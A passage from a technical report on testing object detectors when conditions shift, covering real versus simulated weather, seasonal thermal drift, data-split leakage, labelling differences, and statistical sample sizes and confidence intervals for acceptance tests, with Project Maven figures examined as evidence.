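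The rain result is also in doubt because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, while ACDC as published in 2021 has only 1,000, and the labels for half of those are not public. The counts for the other three conditions, between 487 and 496, are consistent with using only the images whose labels are public. At least 661 of the "rain" images must therefore be duplicates or come from another source. If they include clear-weather images, the true loss in rain is larger than the table shows.

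Taylor and colleagues compared night with day within a single dataset, BDD100K, which avoids the change of country. In this test, described earlier, the miss rate rose from 20% to as much as 36% at night. This is better evidence about darkness than the 50% to 63% in the Swiss test, though it covers only one detector and the traffic at night may differ too.

The evidence on fog conflicts. Taylor and colleagues also tested their detector on DAWN, a set of 1,027 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single confidence threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog, above the permitted 20%. A separate threshold for each condition brought every miss rate just under 20%, but with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. In ACDC, by contrast, fog was the mildest condition, plausibly because the fog in the two datasets differs. Sakaridis and colleagues kept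 ACDC recordings with an "intense presence" of each condition, a criterion that does not specify visibility in metres, so nobody can match their fog to the fog in a contract.

Real fog images are also scarce. Foggy Driving, an older set, has only 101. Mohamed and Huang describe the better-known Seeing Through Fog as limited in scale, and note that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are on the streets in fog. The Swiss images are consistent with this, showing about one person for every two images in fog and nearly two per image at night. A buyer who needs several hundred pedestrians in thick fog may have to hire people to cross a road.

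Labelling is also difficult, because a labeller who sees only the foggy image will miss any pedestrian hidden by the fog, and the test then can't penalise the detector for missing them too. Sakaridis and colleagues had labellers draft their labels from the degraded image, then use a clear image of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in what they could not make out. This took an average of 3.3 hours per image, including outlining every object. A tester who needs only boxes could use the same method in less time, and should at least let labellers watch the video as a pedestrian emerges from the fog.

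### When simulated weather predicts real weather

Simulation can render the same scene in clear and bad weather, with the same targets in the same places. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) uses such pairs to test how well YOLO-based detectors find drones. Snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7. Average precision, at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25, fell by only 8.1 and 6.2 points respectively. Rain had a moderate effect, and falling leaves had almost none. The share of reported boxes that were false hardly changed, so the weather mostly made drones too faint to detect rather than causing false detections.

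Real images partly support this. In the Swiss test, 72% to 81% of the boxes YOLO11m labelled as people were correct in each bad condition, compared with 75% on clear days, even though it found far fewer people. But Faster R-CNN returned more false car boxes at night, about 12.8 per image compared with 9.6 on clear days, as calculated from the published precision and recall. Tests in these conditions therefore need to count false alarms as well as misses.

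*FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated driving scenes at three calibrated fog densities, so a tester can find the density at which a detector fails. The first release labels only four-wheeled vehicles, so it can't yet be used to test a requirement for detecting pedestrians. *FogDrive* recommends checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

Simulated fog can differ from real fog in where it appears and what colour it is. Simulating fog with Koschmieder's law requires the scene distance at every pixel. Many simulators take these distances from a laser scanner with limited range, so they leave the far end of the street clear when fog should hide it first. Others tint the fog blue or green. Mohamed and Huang estimate distance from the photograph itself and base the fog's colour on more than 2,000 real foggy images. In 440 comparisons, people preferred their fog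 to that of an established method 93% of the time.

But simulated fog that looks right to people can still make a detector worse. When Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on their simulated fog and then on real fog at the usual learning rate, the detectors performed worse than those trained on real fog alone. With a tenfold higher rate on the real fog, which lets the network change more, they performed better, but by at most 0.0117 in mean average precision. Taylor and colleagues cite an older experiment in which training on simulated fog helped more, raising average precision for cars from 0.305 to 0.353, although the test had only 33 real images.

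It is most useful for a tester to know whether networks that perform well in simulated weather also perform well in real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines this for networks that label every pixel, using ACDC's images of real weather. A correlation of 1 between the simulated and real results would mean that the networks rank in the same order on both tests.

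| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated snow predicted the networks' ranking on real images well, but simulated fog predicted it poorly. Even simulated frost predicted the ranking in real fog better than simulated fog did. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Performance averaged over all the simulated corruptions correlated strongly with performance on the real images, and the paper concludes that the simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks.

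Part of that agreement probably arises because better networks tend to do better on everything. A high correlation also doesn't establish the size of the loss. If real snow reduced every network's performance by exactly twice as much as simulated snow, the correlation between the losses would be perfect, but the predicted loss would be half the true one. A supplier can therefore reasonably use simulated weather to choose between two versions of a detector. To show that the detector finds 95% of pedestrians in fog, the supplier needs to test it in real fog, or at least in enough real fog to check the simulator at a few measured visibilities.

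Simulations of darkness and of rain on glass need the most caution. Darkening a daytime photograph leaves its shadows in place and doesn't add headlights or the camera noise that comes with low light. Real night images are also much easier to collect than real fog images, so there is little reason to simulate night for a final test.

### The Project Maven figures

Project Maven, a US military programme, has used neural networks to find objects in drone and satellite images since 2017. According to Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), which is based on Katrina Manson's reporting, people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%. Unnamed experts told Manson that Maven's figure could drop as low as 30% in snow or cloud cover, or when the system was searching for a new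 type of object.

A later account presents the numbers with more certainty. Katie Livingstone (2026), writing in Air Force Times, attributes them to "Pentagon data" published by Bloomberg. She applies the 60% to objects in general and says the rate drops "below 30%" in bad weather or poor visibility. She omits the new type of object, which has nothing to do with weather.

Later accounts suggest that unfamiliar surroundings can matter as much as snow. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on the programme, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that early in the war the AI was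 not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks, and that the Americans gathered more satellite images and retrained it. Its failures in snow may therefore be due as much to missing training images as to the effect of snow on image quality.

None of these accounts gives the number of tanks, the resolution of the images, the depth of snow or the meaning of "correctly identify". The 84% and the 60% may not come from the same images. The 30% is even harder to interpret because a visible-light satellite camera can't record a tank under thick cloud, so no detector could find it in the image. Bloomberg reports that the system's software platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months of 2022, so it is unclear which version the figures describe. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information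 requests for years, so outsiders have little chance of checking the figures.

The figures support the modest claim that people close to a large operational system saw it do much worse in conditions it had not been trained for. A buyer can't use them to predict how much performance a detector will lose in snow, and requirements should not use the 60% or 30% figure. The most informative number in the review is less well known. Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Because this is a rate per unit of area, a buyer can calculate that a search of 100 square kilometres would leave someone with about 1,000 false detections to rule out.

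## Testing on new places, seasons, viewpoints and sensors

Project Maven's models did worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, although a photograph of someone in front of green jungle can be as sharp as one of someone on dusty ground. Blur filters and fog chambers can't reproduce changes like this, because the changes don't reduce image quality. Testers have to collect new images that differ from the training images in a known way, and keep the new images out of training.

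| What changes | Example | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A crossing in another town | Every image from some sites |
| Target variant | A new model of delivery van | Every image of some models |
| Viewpoint | A camera on a bridge instead of a car, or a longer range | Every image from some angles or distances |
| Camera | A replacement from another manufacturer | Every image from one camera model |
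| Season | Summer, after training in winter | Every image from some months |

### Why a random split of video frames misleads

Developers often shuffle all their images and set some aside for testing. This is reasonable for unrelated photographs but not for video. If a random 70% of a video's frames go into the training set, a given test frame has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of its two adjacent frames in that set. At 30 frames per second, adjacent frames are almost identical, so a network can score well by memorising the training frames.

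The 99.6% accuracy of the thermal detector in *YOLOatr* comes from a test with this weakness. The images are from the DSIAC database, which has a single one-minute video for each combination of vehicle, distance, and day or night, so any test at a distance used in training has to use frames from the same videos as the training set. The vehicle drives in a circle at 10 miles per hour and moves about 15 centimetres between frames. The developers also tested the detector at a distance they had left out of training.

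| Detector | mAP at training distances (1 to 2.5 km) | mAP at a new distance (3 km) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.994 | 0.263 |
| YOLOatr | 0.996 | 0.377 |

A vehicle looks only 17% smaller at 3 kilometres than at 2.5, which seems too little to explain such a fall. The background also changes, and memorised frames probably inflated the scores at the training distances. The size of that inflation can't be measured because the database has no second video at those distances. Scores at 3 kilometres also varied widely between targets. YOLOatr scored 0.622 on a tank and 0.163 on a pickup truck, though it had scored at least 0.995 on both at the training distances.

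### Splitting by site, date or sensor

A developer should at least assign all frames of a recording to the same data split. *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (2024) does this with about 1.07 million thermal images from one public space. But every split includes clips from every part of the year, so the test contains no new season. A car parked all afternoon could also appear in a training clip and in a test clip from half an hour later. To test on a new season, the developer has to hold out whole months from training.

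A more thorough procedure has five steps:

1. Record the site, date, camera and, if possible, the individual targets for every recording.
2. Decide which of these will change in use.
3. Before training starts, set aside whole groups, such as every recording from three sites.
4. Choose the confidence threshold and the best version of the network on other groups, so that nobody tunes the detector to the test sites.
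5. Make some new recordings at the training sites, for comparison.

When two things will change at once, it helps to test each change alone as well as both together. Suppose a port operator wants to use a boat detector in a second harbour with a different camera. The table gives invented detection rates.

| | Familiar camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harbour | 90% | 80% |
| New harbour | 75% | 55% |

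The new camera alone lowers performance by 10 percentage points, and the new harbour alone lowers it by 15. Together they lower it by 35 points, to 55%. An operator who tested each change alone and added the losses would expect 65%. Testing the two changes only in combination would give the right figure but wouldn't show which change to address.

A drop in score can also arise because the new images are harder for any detector. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained the same YOLOv8 network on different thermal datasets and tested each version on all of them. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, mean average precision at a lenient overlap threshold was between 0.685 and 0.747 on three datasets, but only 0.418 on a fourth, LRDDv3. Suppose a detector scores 0.70 on its own dataset and 0.35 on LRDDv3. It seems to have lost half its performance,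 but even a detector trained on LRDDv3 would do little better. A fairer measure of the cost of moving from dataset A to dataset B is

$$\text{cost of shift} = S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to B}$$

where S is the score and the arrow runs from the training set to the test set. Here the cost is 0.418 − 0.35 = 0.068. The drawback is that someone has to label enough images from B to train a second detector.

The same study found that a thermal camera's automatic gain control could make a detector suddenly lose a drone when the contrast changed. Some of the datasets store thermal images in false colour and others in grey, which may partly explain why it is hard to move between them. A buyer should therefore treat a new colour palette or gain setting as a new camera, even if the hardware is the same.

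### One harbour camera through the seasons

In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues isolated the effect of the seasons by using a single fixed thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They published 298 hours of video, in two-minute clips taken every half hour, with weather records. They then trained two person detectors on February images and tested them on images from other months. The table gives mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

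| Detector | Training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100 from the coldest day in February | 0.801 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 from all of February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 from February and 100 from a week in March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from the coldest day in February | 0.676 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from all of February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
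| Faster R-CNN | 100 from February and 100 from a week in March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

Both detectors did far worse in April and August than in January, although the camera and the harbour were the same. One likely reason is that a person looks bright against the colder quay on a winter night, but can look dark against sun-heated paving on a summer afternoon.

Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because scores were about as low in April as in August, even though April's temperature was much closer to February's. April was also the most humid and wettest month in the records. But the weather explains only a little of the variation between images. Based on the published correlations, temperature accounts for about 7% of the variation in YOLOv5's score, and humidity accounts for about 21% of the variation in Faster R-CNN's.

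These results are often useful evidence of seasonal change, but they are of little use for measuring how a camera's ageing affects detection. The camera recorded from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021, so the August images are six months older than the February ones. To measure the effect of ageing, a tester would need images from the same month in successive years.

The two detectors did best in every test month when all the February training images came from a single day, which contradicts Nikolov and colleagues' conclusion that more varied training images made all their models better and more stable. With only 100 labelled images per test month, the differences may be partly due to chance. The benefit of the March images is clearer, but adding them also doubled the size of the training set. Scores rose even in January, which suggests that some of the gain came from having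 more images of any kind. A third version trained on 200 February images would have shown how much.

Later competitions used video from the same camera, with labels for vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles as well as people. ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)* lists monthly results for detectors trained on one week of images. The organisers' baseline fell from 0.296 in January to 0.098 in June. The winning entry fell from 0.371 to 0.251 in its worst month, July, so better methods reduced the seasonal loss considerably. The winner's best score was 0.454 in September, when the baseline scored only 0.112. The difficult months can therefore differ between detectors, so a buyer can't rely on a list based on a different detector.

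*Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 14 teams submitted final results. The paper still describes failures that depend on the month, along with many errors in placing and classifying boxes. A requirement for an outdoor thermal camera should set a performance level for each season, because a yearly average could hide a summer in which the detector is nearly useless.

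### A new sensor and a view from above

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that failed when its images changed. According to the news article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

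The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is more than the "subtle tweak" the article describes. Separating their effects would take eight tests, one for each combination of old and new conditions. The change of angle alone could easily explain the result, because a vehicle's outline from above has little in common with its outline from the side.

The public account consists of Simpson's spoken remarks. He did not identify the dataset, the number of images, the type of network or a test report, and he gave no figure for how well the program did on familiar images. The 25% could be the share of missiles found or the share of reports that were correct. The 90% could be an average confidence score or the share of answers given with high confidence. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how much another recogniser's performance would drop. The case is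 still a useful warning about fallbacks, because if the program really was this confident, a rule that brought in a human only when confidence was low would rarely have applied.

### Training on simulated images, testing on real ones

Simpson blamed unsuitable training data. Developers can collect more pictures of pedestrians from a new angle fairly easily, but pictures of rare military vehicles are much harder to get, so some developers simulate them. They then have to test how well a detector trained on simulated images works on real ones.

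d’Acremont and colleagues made three sets of simulated thermal images of vehicles. The crudest gave each vehicle flat, uniform hot spots. A better one modelled how heat spreads across each surface, and the best also used measurements from real vehicles and real thermal images. They trained a support vector machine, which is an older kind of classifier, and five neural networks on each set, then tested them on 40,000 real images. The table gives gains in identification, relative to training on the crudest set, for four of the networks.

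| Network | Heat modelled | Heat modelled and calibrated on real measurements |
|---|---|---|
| d’Acremont and colleagues' own | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| Rodgers and colleagues' | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| Bilinear CNN | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Inception v3 | 0.8% | 9.0% |

More realistic training images helped every network, but the comparison with the least realistic set is unfair. That set had six vehicles while the others had eight, and one of the two extra trucks also appeared in the real test. A network trained on the least realistic set therefore could never identify that truck. Comparing the two more realistic sets is fairer because they contain the same vehicles. In that comparison, calibration improved identification for all six methods and recognition for five.

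The tables give only gains, so they don't show how many real vehicles the best network identified. Scores on the real images also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8% for d'Acremont and colleagues' own network and 8.2% for a variant with a different activation function. A buyer considering a detector trained this way should ask for results from several runs and check that the real images used to calibrate the simulation are not also in the test.

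Westlake (2021), in *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers*, reports a high absolute score. He generated 972,000 simulated thermal images of ships and used them to train a YOLOv3 detector, which after further improvements reached an F-score of 0.945 on real video. The F-score combines precision P and recall R:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision and recall of 0.945 each would give this result. But the test used a single cluttered video sequence, so it shows that a detector can transfer from simulated to real images but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

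Simulated images can also supplement real ones, with mixed results. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, adding images with simulated seasons and weather to the training set left a drone detector's overall score on one real dataset essentially unchanged. The share of large drones it missed fell by 18.9 percentage points, but the share of the smallest drones it missed rose by 3.0 points. Distant drones look small, so a buyer who needs early warning of them would probably be worse off with a detector trained on the added images.

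**From visible light to infrared.** Developers can also start by training on visible-light photographs, which are plentiful. In the tests by Medeiros and colleagues described earlier, a detector trained only on colour photographs scored about three-quarters as high on thermal images of pedestrians as it did after thermal training. A person's outline is similar in both kinds of image, which may be why the detector did this well without thermal training.

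*YOLOatr* found no such benefit for distant vehicles. Starting from weights learned on visible photographs gave slightly worse results than starting from random ones, and the paper suggests that features learned in colour don't match thermal targets. However, the pretrained network had only 40 passes through the thermal images, with part of it frozen for the first 30, while the randomly initialised one had 100. The vehicles also covered only a few pixels, too few to show much of an outline. The two studies therefore don't conflict, and the simplest way to find out which case applies is to run a visible-light detector on a few hundred labelled thermal images.

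### When the labels change instead of the scene

A different team often labels the images from a new site, and its labelling habits can look like a distribution shift. *How robust are deep object detectors to variability in ground truth* tested how such habits affect training by changing the centre and size of the true boxes in a large set of infrared images, either in the same way every time or at random. Consistent errors did not reduce performance, but the network learned them, so oversized training boxes led to oversized detections. Random errors reduced performance substantially.

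Consistent errors are harmless only if the test labels share them. Suppose a detector trained on tight boxes draws a perfect tight box around every target at a new site, but the labellers there drew boxes 20% wider and 20% taller. The IoU is then 1/(1.2 × 1.2) = 0.69. Every detection passes the 0.5 threshold, so AP50 stays at 1.0. But the detections pass only the lowest four of the ten thresholds in the COCO version of mean average precision, so that score falls to 0.4 although the detector has made no mistakes.

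A perfect detection of a small target can fail even under the lenient rule. If the target covers 4 × 4 pixels and the labeller leaves a one-pixel margin all round, the IoU is only 16/36, or 0.44.

Before attributing a drop in performance to the new site, the tester should have both teams label the same 100 or so images, taken from both sites, and compare their boxes. If the teams disagree by about as much as the detector's boxes differ from the labels, the labels may explain the drop. Scoring by the distance between box centres also helps, because a margin that is equal on all sides doesn't move the centre.

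### Does a good score on familiar images carry over?

COCO-O, the benchmark used earlier to explain effective robustness, provides broad evidence on whether the best detector on familiar images is also the best elsewhere. This matters to buyers because collecting images from new places is expensive. Mao and colleagues gathered 6,782 images of the 80 kinds of object in COCO, in six unfamiliar forms: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They tested more than 100 detectors on these images. Faster R-CNN, which scored 0.374 on ordinary photographs, scored 0.251 in bad weather and 0.098 on sketches.

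COCO-O is mainly useful for comparing detectors. It includes images such as tattoos of bicycles, which few buyers need to detect and which differ from ordinary photos far more than images from a new town do. The table adds two newer results from *DINOv3* (2025). "Extra data" means the detector was trained on more than the standard collections, COCO and ImageNet.

| Detector | Extra data | COCO | COCO-O |
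|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | No | 0.295 | 0.136 |
| Faster R-CNN | No | 0.374 | 0.164 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | No | 0.423 | 0.191 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN with Swin-B | No | 0.519 | 0.255 |
| ViTDet-H | No | 0.587 | 0.343 |
| GLIP-L | Yes | 0.514 | 0.480 |
| EVA | Yes | 0.642 | 0.578 |
| EVA-02 | Yes | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| DINOv3 | Yes | 0.656 | 0.664 |

For the older detectors, the score on familiar data is a good guide to the score on new data. Multiplying it by 0.45 gives 0.133 for SSD, 0.168 for Faster R-CNN and 0.190 for Hybrid Task Cascade, all within 0.005 of the measured scores. Mao and colleagues chose 0.45 to fit such detectors, so some agreement is inevitable. The seasonal tests in Aalborg fit the same pattern, since YOLOv5 beat Faster R-CNN in every month.

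The rule does not hold between detectors with different training data. GLIP-L, which was trained on a very large number of images paired with text, scored slightly lower than the Swin-B detector on COCO but nearly twice as high on COCO-O. The rule can also fail between detectors trained on the same images. The scores of the two YOLO versions above differed by 0.002 at familiar distances and by 0.114 at a new one. When two detectors both score close to 1, the test is too easy to show a difference between them.

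The rule also fails with large-scale pretraining. *WALDO* (2026) used several large pretrained networks to build detectors that find a particular object given one example of it. When training included the 20 test objects, three of the networks scored between 0.50 and 0.53, so a buyer comparing them on familiar objects would have seen almost no difference. When training left those objects out, DINOv3 lost 0.06 to 0.09, while PE-Spatial and C-RADIOv4 lost about 0.28.

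So a buyer can use the familiar score to shortlist detectors with similar training, but not to predict how far any detector's score will fall at a new site, because the factor of 0.45 applies only to COCO-O. Finding the factor for a new site would require labelled images from that site, and the buyer could use those to test the detector directly.

Large pretrained detectors score far higher on COCO-O than Faster R-CNN did, but their scores don't show that they have solved the problem of distribution shift. DINOv3 is a network with 7 billion parameters that learned from images without labels. A detector with 100 million parameters, trained on top of the unchanged network, scored higher on COCO-O than on COCO itself. COCO-O's sketches and tattoos are surely not easier to recognise than photographs, so the two collections must differ in other ways, and a detector could score equally on both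 while still losing accuracy because of the shift.

Mao and colleagues, who collected COCO-O from the internet, warned in 2023 that large pretrained detectors may do well on it because similar images were in their training data. That isn't necessarily a fault for a buyer, because a detector that has learned from pictures of many towns is a better choice for a new town. But the advantage may not extend to images that are rare online, such as thermal views of a harbour or the output of a new military sensor.

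Speed is another obstacle. In Mao and colleagues' tests, EVA processed 0.8 images per second and GLIP-L 0.5, while YOLOv7 processed 161. The car in the earlier braking example had half a second to find a pedestrian on a wet road, less time than either large detector needed for one image. YOLOv7 scored 0.512 on COCO and 0.290 on COCO-O, so the detectors fast enough for that car had gained much less. Newer hardware and smaller versions of the large networks may narrow the gap, but a supplier should test the version that will run in the car.

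Pretrained networks still rely on the background. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) measured how often such networks could match an object to another image of the same kind of object, first with the whole scene and then with the object alone. The success rate fell from 65.0% to 45.0% for DINOv2 and from 57.1% to 28.3% for SigLIP 2. However, this test measured retrieval rather than detection, and removing a background is harsher than changing it. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) offers a closer test for detectors, COCO-Background, which keeps every object in place and swaps the scene behind it for an unrelated one. A developer could similarly paste pedestrians onto street scenes from the new town before paying for a recording there, although some of any drop in performance may come from the pasted images looking unnatural.

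## Deciding whether the detector passes

In a test in a new town, a detector might find 90 out of 100 pedestrians. Another 100 pedestrians from the same town would probably give a slightly different count. Before deciding whether the detector passes, the tester has to work out how far the measured rate could be from the detector's long-run detection rate. The buyer and supplier also have to agree in advance what happens if the result is too uncertain to decide.

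### What a small count can show

In the Swiss weather test, Mahin and colleagues report that YOLOv8m had a recall of 0.2273 on trucks at night. There were only 22 trucks, so it found five. The standard way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For k targets found out of n, the exact version runs from p_L to p_U, where

$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

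X is the number of targets that a detector with the given true rate would find in a test of n targets. A detector with a true rate below p_L would rarely find as many targets as the tested detector did, and one with a true rate above p_U would rarely find so few.

| Detector and test | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m, trucks at night | 5 of 22 | 23% | 8–45% |
| Faster R-CNN, trucks at night | 9 of 22 | 41% | 21–64% |
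| YOLOv8m, buses in fog | 17 of 23 | 74% | 52–90% |

A buyer can conclude that YOLOv8m detects fewer than half of such trucks at night, but can't tell whether it detects one in ten or four in ten. It would clearly fail a 60% requirement. The result for buses is less clear, because a true rate of 60% or 85% would fit it equally well. These intervals assume that the targets are independent, so they are too narrow if the same truck appears in several images.

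Faster R-CNN found nine trucks and YOLOv8m found five, which is weak evidence that Faster R-CNN is better. Both detectors were tested on the same trucks, so only the trucks that one found and the other missed help to compare them. In the best case for Faster R-CNN, it found all five trucks that YOLOv8m found, plus four more. If the detectors were equally good, all four disagreements would still favor Faster R-CNN one time in 16.

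Kerekes (2008) complained that researchers often present detection rates as precise values, without error bars, after testing on very few targets. The usual textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for small tests and gives an interval of zero width for a perfect score. *Confidence intervals*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, recommends the Wilson interval instead for almost any sample size. The exact interval is slightly too wide, which is acceptable in a safety test.

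### How many targets a test needs

The simplest acceptance test allows no misses. A detector with a true detection rate of p finds all of n independent targets with probability pⁿ. To show a rate of at least p with confidence c, the tester needs enough targets to make that probability no greater than 1 − c:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln p}$$

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Targets, all found |
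|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A zero-miss test needs few targets, but it often rejects good detectors. At every level in the table, a detector with half the allowed miss rate fails about 77% of the time.

Aerospace companies use the 29-target test to qualify people who inspect metal parts for cracks. According to ASTM's *Data Points*, an inspector who misses one crack may get 17 more, and passes by finding all 17. This second chance raises the risk of a wrong pass above 5%. Someone whose true detection rate is exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first attempt and a further 2.5% chance of passing at the second, for a total of 7.2%. Finding 45 of 46 cracks would show a 90% rate with 95% confidence if the test had been fixed at 46 cracks in advance.

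It is better to allow some misses from the start and use more targets. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing simulated robots, lists the number of trials needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The same numbers apply to a detector that must find 95% of targets. The last column adds the chance of passing for a detector whose true detection rate is 98%.

| Misses allowed | Independent targets | Chance that a 98% detector passes |
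|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40% |
| 2 | 105 | 65% |
| 5 | 184 | 83% |
| 10 | 306 | 95% |

Wiesbrock gives an approximate formula for choosing the size of a test from both risks:

$$n \ge \frac{\left(z_s\sqrt{p(1-p)} + z_b\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p)^2}$$

Here p₀ is the highest miss rate the buyer will accept and p is the miss rate the supplier expects. The value z_s depends on the supplier's risk of failing with a good detector, and z_b on the buyer's risk of passing a bad one. If the supplier's risk is 20% and the buyer's is 5%, z_s is 0.84 and z_b is 1.645. With a required detection rate of 95%, the test then needs about 250 targets for a detector that finds 98% of them, but about 2,700 for one that finds 96%. A supplier whose detector barely meets the requirement may find it cheaper to improve the detector than to run a test large enough to show that it passes.

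False alarms need their own limit and sample. In *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, a NASA guide to crack inspection, Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) say the test plan should set the highest acceptable rate of false calls. To show with 95% confidence that it produces at most one false box per 1,000 images, a detector must produce none in 2,996 independent images, or no more than one in a sample of about 4,750.

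### A thousand frames of one van

All these sample sizes assume independent targets. If a detector finds the same white van in 1,000 successive frames, the tester has learned a lot about that van and very little about vans. When there are m frames of each vehicle, N frames in total are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation ρ is 0 if the results for two frames of the same vehicle are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With ρ at 0.5, 1,000 frames of 50 vehicles are worth about 95 independent trials, and 1,000 frames of one van are worth two.

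Another common formula can mislead here. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where N is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring ones. If ρ is 0.8, 18,000 observations count as 2,000 independent ones. The formula assumes that the correlation fades with time, which is plausible for a long recording of changing traffic but wrong for a single van, whose paint is the same in the last frame as in the first.

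Correlation between frames of the same sign can greatly increase the number of frames a test needs. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples would keep the measured miss rate of the taxiing aircraft's detector within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. With 20 frames of each sign and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the same precision would take about 277,000 frames of nearly 14,000 signs. Pai's figure is a worst case that holds for any miss rate. For a miss rate near 10%, the usual approximation gives only about 6,800 independent samples, but few airports have enough signs even for that.

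Testers can avoid estimating ρ by counting each encounter once, as the crossing requirement does by using only the first image taken within 50 metres. If the score has to use every frame, they can resample whole encounters, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Group the results by encounter.
2. Draw encounters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
3. Calculate the score from all the frames of the encounters drawn.
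4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

Suppose a test has 25 frames of each of 40 vehicles, and the detector finds 36 of the vehicles in all 25 of their frames and the other four in none. The detection rate is 90% whether we count frames or vehicles. Treating the 1,000 frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. Resampling the vehicles gives 80% to 97.5%, and the exact binomial interval for 36 out of 40 vehicles is 76% to 97%.

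The right unit to resample may be larger than a vehicle. If all the fog images come from three mornings, the vehicles share the same three instances of fog. Resampling cannot show how the detector would perform in other fog, so the tester needs images from more foggy mornings.

### Intervals for average precision

The tester can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for average precision (AP), but not the exact interval, because AP is not a simple proportion. In each round, the tester pools the boxes from the scenes drawn, ranks them again by confidence and recalculates AP. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images to text, uses the same approach with 5,000 rounds, drawing each image together with all its captions and degraded copies. An interval for retained performance should likewise keep the clean and degraded versions of a scene together, and a comparison of two detectors should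 use the same draws for both.

Resampling single frames from a video would make the confidence interval too narrow. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), which monitors small networks on streams of data, resamples frames for its precision-recall score but whole events for its detection delay. For a traffic detector, resampling whole events is safer for both measures.

The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few targets. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared interval methods on 24 medical tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. A reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, and averages that weight classes equally needed more cases than averages over all cases. They did not test object detection, but mean average precision also weights classes equally, so its interval probably needs many examples of the rarest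 class.

Two failures are easy to spot. If a class appears in only three of 40 scenes, about 4% of the draws contain none of them, so the class's AP is undefined in those draws. If the detector finds every object, every draw gives a perfect detection rate and the interval has no width, so the zero-miss formula is the right method for that case.

### Twenty conditions at once

Suppose a contract lists 20 conditions, and a detector that is good enough in all of them has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that it fails at least one is

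$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

Buyers can deal with this in several ways.

**A worst-condition rule** requires a pass in every condition. It protects the buyer well, because a detector that is inadequate in fog must still pass the fog test, however well it does elsewhere. If each test has a 5% risk of passing an inadequate detector, the risk of such a detector passing the whole set is no higher. The rule is harder on the supplier, because a good detector can fail a test by chance. With 306 targets per condition and 10 misses allowed, a detector that finds 98% of targets in every condition passes all 20 tests only 39% of the time. With 538 targets per condition and 20 misses allowed, also from *CORE-RL*, it passes about 94% of the time, but the full test then needs 10,760 targets.

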